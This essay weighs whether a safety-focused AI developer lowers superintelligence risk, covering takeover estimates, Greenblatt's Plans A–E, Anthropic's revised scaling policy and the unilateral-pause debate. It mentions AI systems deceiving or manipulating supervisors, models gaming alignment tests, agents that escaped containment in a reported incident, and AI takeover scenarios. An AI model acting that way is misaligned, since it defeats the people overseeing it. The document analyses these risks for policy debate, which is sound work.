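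How much a developer's care helps with superintelligence depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If alignment mainly requires competent operations by people who care about the outcome, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has things to fix but could plausibly manage it. If it requires much more than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. Google's accident was the first kind of problem, because someone who knew what to look for could measure the damage and undo it. A flaw that stayed hidden until the first attempt that has to succeed would be the second kind.

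### Estimates of what care is worth

No experiment can measure how much a developer's care would lower the risk from superintelligence, so any figure is an estimate. Some of the more hopeful estimates come from people who take the danger seriously.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that there was a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of alignment hardly grew and had no surprising breakthroughs. He thought aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly be easy or "fiendishly hard". There are many cases between these extremes in which a modest effort decides the outcome.

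Karnofsky's main example is accurate training. If developers reward an AI so accurately that it almost never gains by deceiving or manipulating its supervisors, he thinks there is a real hope that it will learn to do what the supervisors intend, and will keep doing so when it has a chance to take over. Fairly modest progress in methods for checking an AI's work could make the rewards much more accurate, and a careful developer would adopt those methods even when they slowed it down. Better security would also help, because if a thief needed months to steal a model and get it working, the developer would have those months for safety work.

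Karnofsky saw no reason to put the odds above even that AI would become very powerful, relative to its supervisors, before anyone had an aligned human-level system to work with. MIRI's researchers think alignment will fail even if that doesn't happen, so they would not find much hope in his estimate. Karnofsky also disclosed a conflict of interest, since his wife is Anthropic's president and owns a large stake in the company. He has since co-written *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* for the company with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). The report found a very low risk from the models of summer 2025, a much narrower claim than the one he made in 2023.

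Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, earlier put the risk at 10 to 20% if AI companies follow a reasonable plan, and he called that unacceptable. His estimate is far below MIRI's, but no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk with everyone's lives.

The most detailed comparison is *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), by Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt. It describes five situations, which differ in how much political will there is to prevent a takeover and how much time this provides. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, to work on alignment. It then makes a handoff, letting AI systems take over alignment research and the main decisions about their successors.

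| Plan | Time for safety work | Effort | Estimated takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation, heavy investment in safety and slow, controlled development | 7% |
| B | 1–3 years | The US government secures time for a focused safety effort | Between A and E |
| C | 2–9 months | The leading company spends its lead on alignment, then makes a quick and possibly "janky" handoff | Between A and E |
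| D | Little or none | A small team inside the company works with limited computing power | Between A and E |
| E | None | Hardly anyone works on the problem | 75% |

Most of the gap between 7% and 75% is not between careful and reckless companies, because Plans A and B need governments to act. A company acting alone can choose only Plan C, D or E, so the relevant comparison is C against D and E. Even Plan E leaves a one-in-four chance of avoiding takeover, which fits Karnofsky's view that minimal effort might be enough.

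Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders have the most influence. Suppose such work makes Plan C ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely. The average risk then falls by a tenth of the difference between the two plans' risks. With invented risks of 30% for C and 50% for D, that is 0.1 × (50 − 30) = 2 percentage points. Both plans' risks are between 7% and 75%, so the fall can't exceed 0.1 × 68 = 6.8 points. If a company were certain to build the first superintelligence, moving from D to C would lower the risk by the full difference, which is 20 points in the invented case.

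On MIRI's view, the same change lowers the risk very little. If the risk is at least 95% whatever the company does, C and D differ by at most five points, so shifting ten points of probability between them lowers the average by at most half a point.

### How far to trust the numbers

These figures are judgements by informed people, who have no past superintelligences to study and no accepted way to check their estimates. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether stronger AI systems would try to take control from humans. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work together, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

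A 2026 roadmap for Plan C, which credits its ideas to "Ryan and Thomas", is more pessimistic than Shlegeris's earlier estimate. It assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months. It also assumes that they will lean towards proceeding and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their odds of winning. Even with the lead and the sacrifices, it describes misaligned takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan". If we read that as a risk of about 50% and keep Greenblatt's 75% for Plan E, a careful leader is a third less likely to lose control than a company that makes almost no effort. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would then lower the average risk by at most 2.5 points.

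These people all think that care helps, but their estimates differ widely. The gap between 50% and Shlegeris's 10 to 20% may come from different assumptions about what a "reasonable plan" includes and how much time the company has.

The plans also differ in the conditions around the company. A world where a leading company gives up months of progress for safety probably also has clearer evidence of danger, more concerned staff and better alignment research. Some of the drop in risk from Plan E to Plan C would come from those conditions, so a company that adopted Plan C's policies without them should expect a smaller drop.

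How much care lowers the risk also depends on the developer's lead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes careful companies using up their lead at the last possible moment, so that the most advanced AI systems can help with alignment research. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if there is no global pause. The shortest lead in Greenblatt's version, two months, is only a little longer than the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November. A company with no lead cannot carry out Plan C, however careful it is, unless its rivals agree to wait.

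## Does a careful company at the frontier lower the risk for everyone?

Anthropic's leaders believe that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour by drawing them into a "Race to the Top". This is Anthropic's main justification for building a technology that it considers dangerous.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei describes several ways a careful company could lower the risk for everyone. Other companies can copy safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so competitors have to adopt similar practices or lose recruits. Detailed public analyses of the risks also help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He insists that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

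His most specific evidence concerns recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

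Sources outside Anthropic offer some support for the idea that a careful company lowers the risk for everyone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Laws also bind companies that would not copy a rival voluntarily. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly hostile critique, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But nobody has measured how much risk this removed, and the practices that spread most easily, such as publishing a framework, may not be the ones that would prevent an AI takeover.

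A leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, but Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In October he told Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" from the frontier. Calvin had listed things that looked more like plain racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. As Mowshowitz recounts, Amodei called these ordinary business and replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos, supporting California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Both lists are accurate as far as they go, but a frontier company's ordinary business speeds up the field.

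Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic starts two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade if the best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei's essay gives this objection some support, because he concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

### Adding up the total risk

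Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on a few quantities. If the first superintelligence settles the outcome, then

total risk = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

where *p* is the chance that the careful company gets there first, *c* is the risk from its system and *r* is the risk from a rival's. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Careful company first (*p*) | Its risk (*c*) | Rivals' risk (*r*) | Total |
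|---|---|---|---|---|
| No careful company | 0% | n/a | 45% | 45% |
| It enters and rivals don't change | 40% | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| It enters and rivals hurry | 40% | 20% | 62% | 45% |
| It enters and rivals copy its methods | 40% | 20% | 35% | 29% |
| It enters but competition erodes its care | 40% | 40% | 45% | 43% |
| Superintelligence is nearly always fatal | 40% | 95% | 99% | 97% |

In the second case, the company lowers the total risk by ten percentage points. That benefit disappears if racing raises the rivals' risk from 45% to about 62%. The less likely the company is to win, the smaller the rise needed to cancel the benefit. If *p* were only 20%, a rise to about 51% would be enough. A safety-focused company that trails the leaders can therefore do net harm by making them only slightly more reckless.

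In the last row, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the main effect of another competitor is to bring the date closer, leaving people fewer years to live and governments less time to agree on a halt. The formula leaves out timing, so it makes the careful company look better than it should, even on less pessimistic assumptions. If more years of research would lower both *c* and *r*, a company that shortens the race raises both.

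### Whether care survives competition

The formula also treats the company's carefulness as fixed. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says safe development depends on three things: progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back capabilities when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. A company can invest in safety methods and risk evaluation whatever its rivals do. Holding back capabilities is harder because rivals may use the time to overtake it.

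Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 defined levels of AI capability and the safety measures each level required. It included the company's best-known promise, which GovAI describes as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which it said would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

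The new version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the commitment to halt. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. A week earlier, Amodei had admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*).

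Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gave a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones, though he conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke a contract. But it also means the old pledge never offered much protection in a race, when people would most want to rely on it.

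Under an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if the company has a lead but cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must delay development as needed until it can or until it has used up the lead. The company also promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. The reasoning is coherent, since a company that falls behind lowers *p*. But the policy ties the amount of care to the size of the lead, and a promise to match others would not raise standards if every company made the same one.

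Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. That is one person's judgement, but few people have worked at both.

In November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also said that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company was ready to extend the pretraining delay, and that no incident had prompted it. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock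 market debut, so the company was still willing to delay some work despite commercial pressure. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) said that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work.

### How much time the measures buy

The value of these measures depends on how long they postpone dangerous systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delay with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to observe the longer waits in the table.

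| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
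| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the loop in which each AI model helps build the next, but researchers can still use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic would also have to keep a 14-day wait in place for many generations of AI models to gain a month, and so far it has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

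Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may lose Anthropic much of its lead and still give the world almost no extra time, because its rivals keep working.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped for much more. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from today's stronger models. Gould and Bostock conclude that his concrete proposals would gain less than a year. Lifland thinks a year or two would not be enough anyway, and that making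 the risk very small would take "many years" of slowdown. He expects this to require an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China.

These two estimates come from models with wide uncertainty and are not independent. Still, the 14-day estimate for one company waiting would have to be many times too low for the real delay to be close to a year.

### Should a careful company stop by itself?

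If a company gains so little time by slowing down alone, it could stop altogether. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the AI industry, argued against this in "Against SURA" (Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. Under SURA, careful companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and their worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. Worried countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

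Alexander would prefer that everyone, including governments, pause together. If that fails, he wants the most careful companies to agree among themselves to pause. But he thinks a global pause is unlikely, so he wants to protect the chances of Plan C, in which a careful leader uses its lead to work on alignment. In the invented example, a careful company that leaves the race reduces *p* from 40% to zero and raises the total risk from 35% to 45%.

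That calculation assumes that nobody else reacts. Irving (2026) says in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with the whole industry. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

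Such a pause is worth trying if others are likely enough to join. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a failed pause cuts the company's chance of being first from 40% to 35%, which raises the total risk from 35% to 36.25%. If a successful pause would halve the original risk to 17.5%, trying one lowers the expected risk when the chance of success is above about 7%. A long pause would reduce the company's chance of being first by more, and a company with a very small lead might never catch up.

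Alexander might prefer that a company promise to pause only if its rivals do. Irving thinks such a promise is not necessarily easier to get than an actual pause. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were cooperating, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

The case for staying in the race also depends on the company having a lead when it matters. CA23 believes that Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead to work on alignment, and then push on to superintelligence. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month in the current situation, which is shorter than the lead in any version of Plan C in Greenblatt's comparison. A company that expects such a short lead gives up less by stopping early.

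Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants companies to stop unconditionally. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. He calculates that even if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, a 14-day wait for each adds only 84 days. He objects most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

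Alexander compares unilateral stopping to asking Ukraine to surrender, or one nuclear power to disarm while its enemies keep their weapons. Pace (2026) responds in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* with the analogy of an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one. The analogies differ mainly in *c*, since Ukraine's weapons are unlikely to kill everyone in Ukraine. Alexander's comparison is fair if a careful company's superintelligence is reasonably safe, but Pace's fits better if it is nearly as dangerous as a rival's. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander accepts that stopping alone makes more sense if alignment is very unlikely to succeed under Plan C. Mowshowitz is unsure about that, but expects moderate versions of SURA to help even Plan C.

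Soares doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one could do it more safely than the competition. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he writes that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, lobbying for binding limits on every company matters more than waiting voluntarily.

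### What the winner would do with its lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China and guard its AI companies' secrets much more closely. He argued that a lead of a year or two would leave time to slow down for safety at the critical moment, while a lead of a month or two would force a reckless rush. His reasoning about long leads is sound, but according to Amodei's November essay, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A public effort to stay ahead also gives China a reason to hurry.

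Building superintelligence first is not enough for a careful company to lower everyone's risk if rivals can still build their own. Suppose the careful company's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a reckless rival's follows with an independent risk of 45%, and the first system does nothing about the second. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.55 = 56%, higher than the 45% if only the rival had built one. To lower the risk, the careful company has to stop its rivals, defend against their systems or persuade them to adopt its methods.

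Yudkowsky calls a drastic step that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI a "pivotal act". His example is a system that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. Such an act might remove the risk from later systems, but it would mean giving enormous power to a system whose alignment nobody had tested in that role. It would also give one company power over every government. Rivals who expected such an act would have good reason to race, steal the system or attack first. CA23 describes the last stage of Anthropic's strategy as a gamble on a pivotal act, though Amodei's public plan is for governments to coordinate the pace of development.

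The winner could instead place its system under a process shared with other countries, with agreed limits on further development and a share of the benefits for everyone. Rivals would then have less to fear from losing, but the parties would have to negotiate this process before anyone won, because promises from a company with overwhelming power are hard to enforce. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C because any group can decide that it is the good side and must therefore get ahead. He reminds Alexander of his old advice to prefer methods that work better for good people than for bad ones, which racing for a decisive lead does not, since it works equally well for both.

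In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne raise a different worry, that safety work could make an eventual AI disaster worse. They assume that AI systems will fail eventually, that stronger systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety work lets developers build stronger systems before the failure comes. Similarly, a climber who is sure to fall will fall farther if better equipment lets them climb higher. The argument fails if people can solve alignment, or if they use the extra time to stop building stronger systems.

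It is more plausible as a warning about patches that stop small failures without removing their cause. The Hugging Face incident was one of the two things that convinced Amodei to call for a slower pace. If better containment had kept those agents in, OpenAI could have built stronger agents with the same tendencies, and the rest of the industry would have had less reason to slow down.
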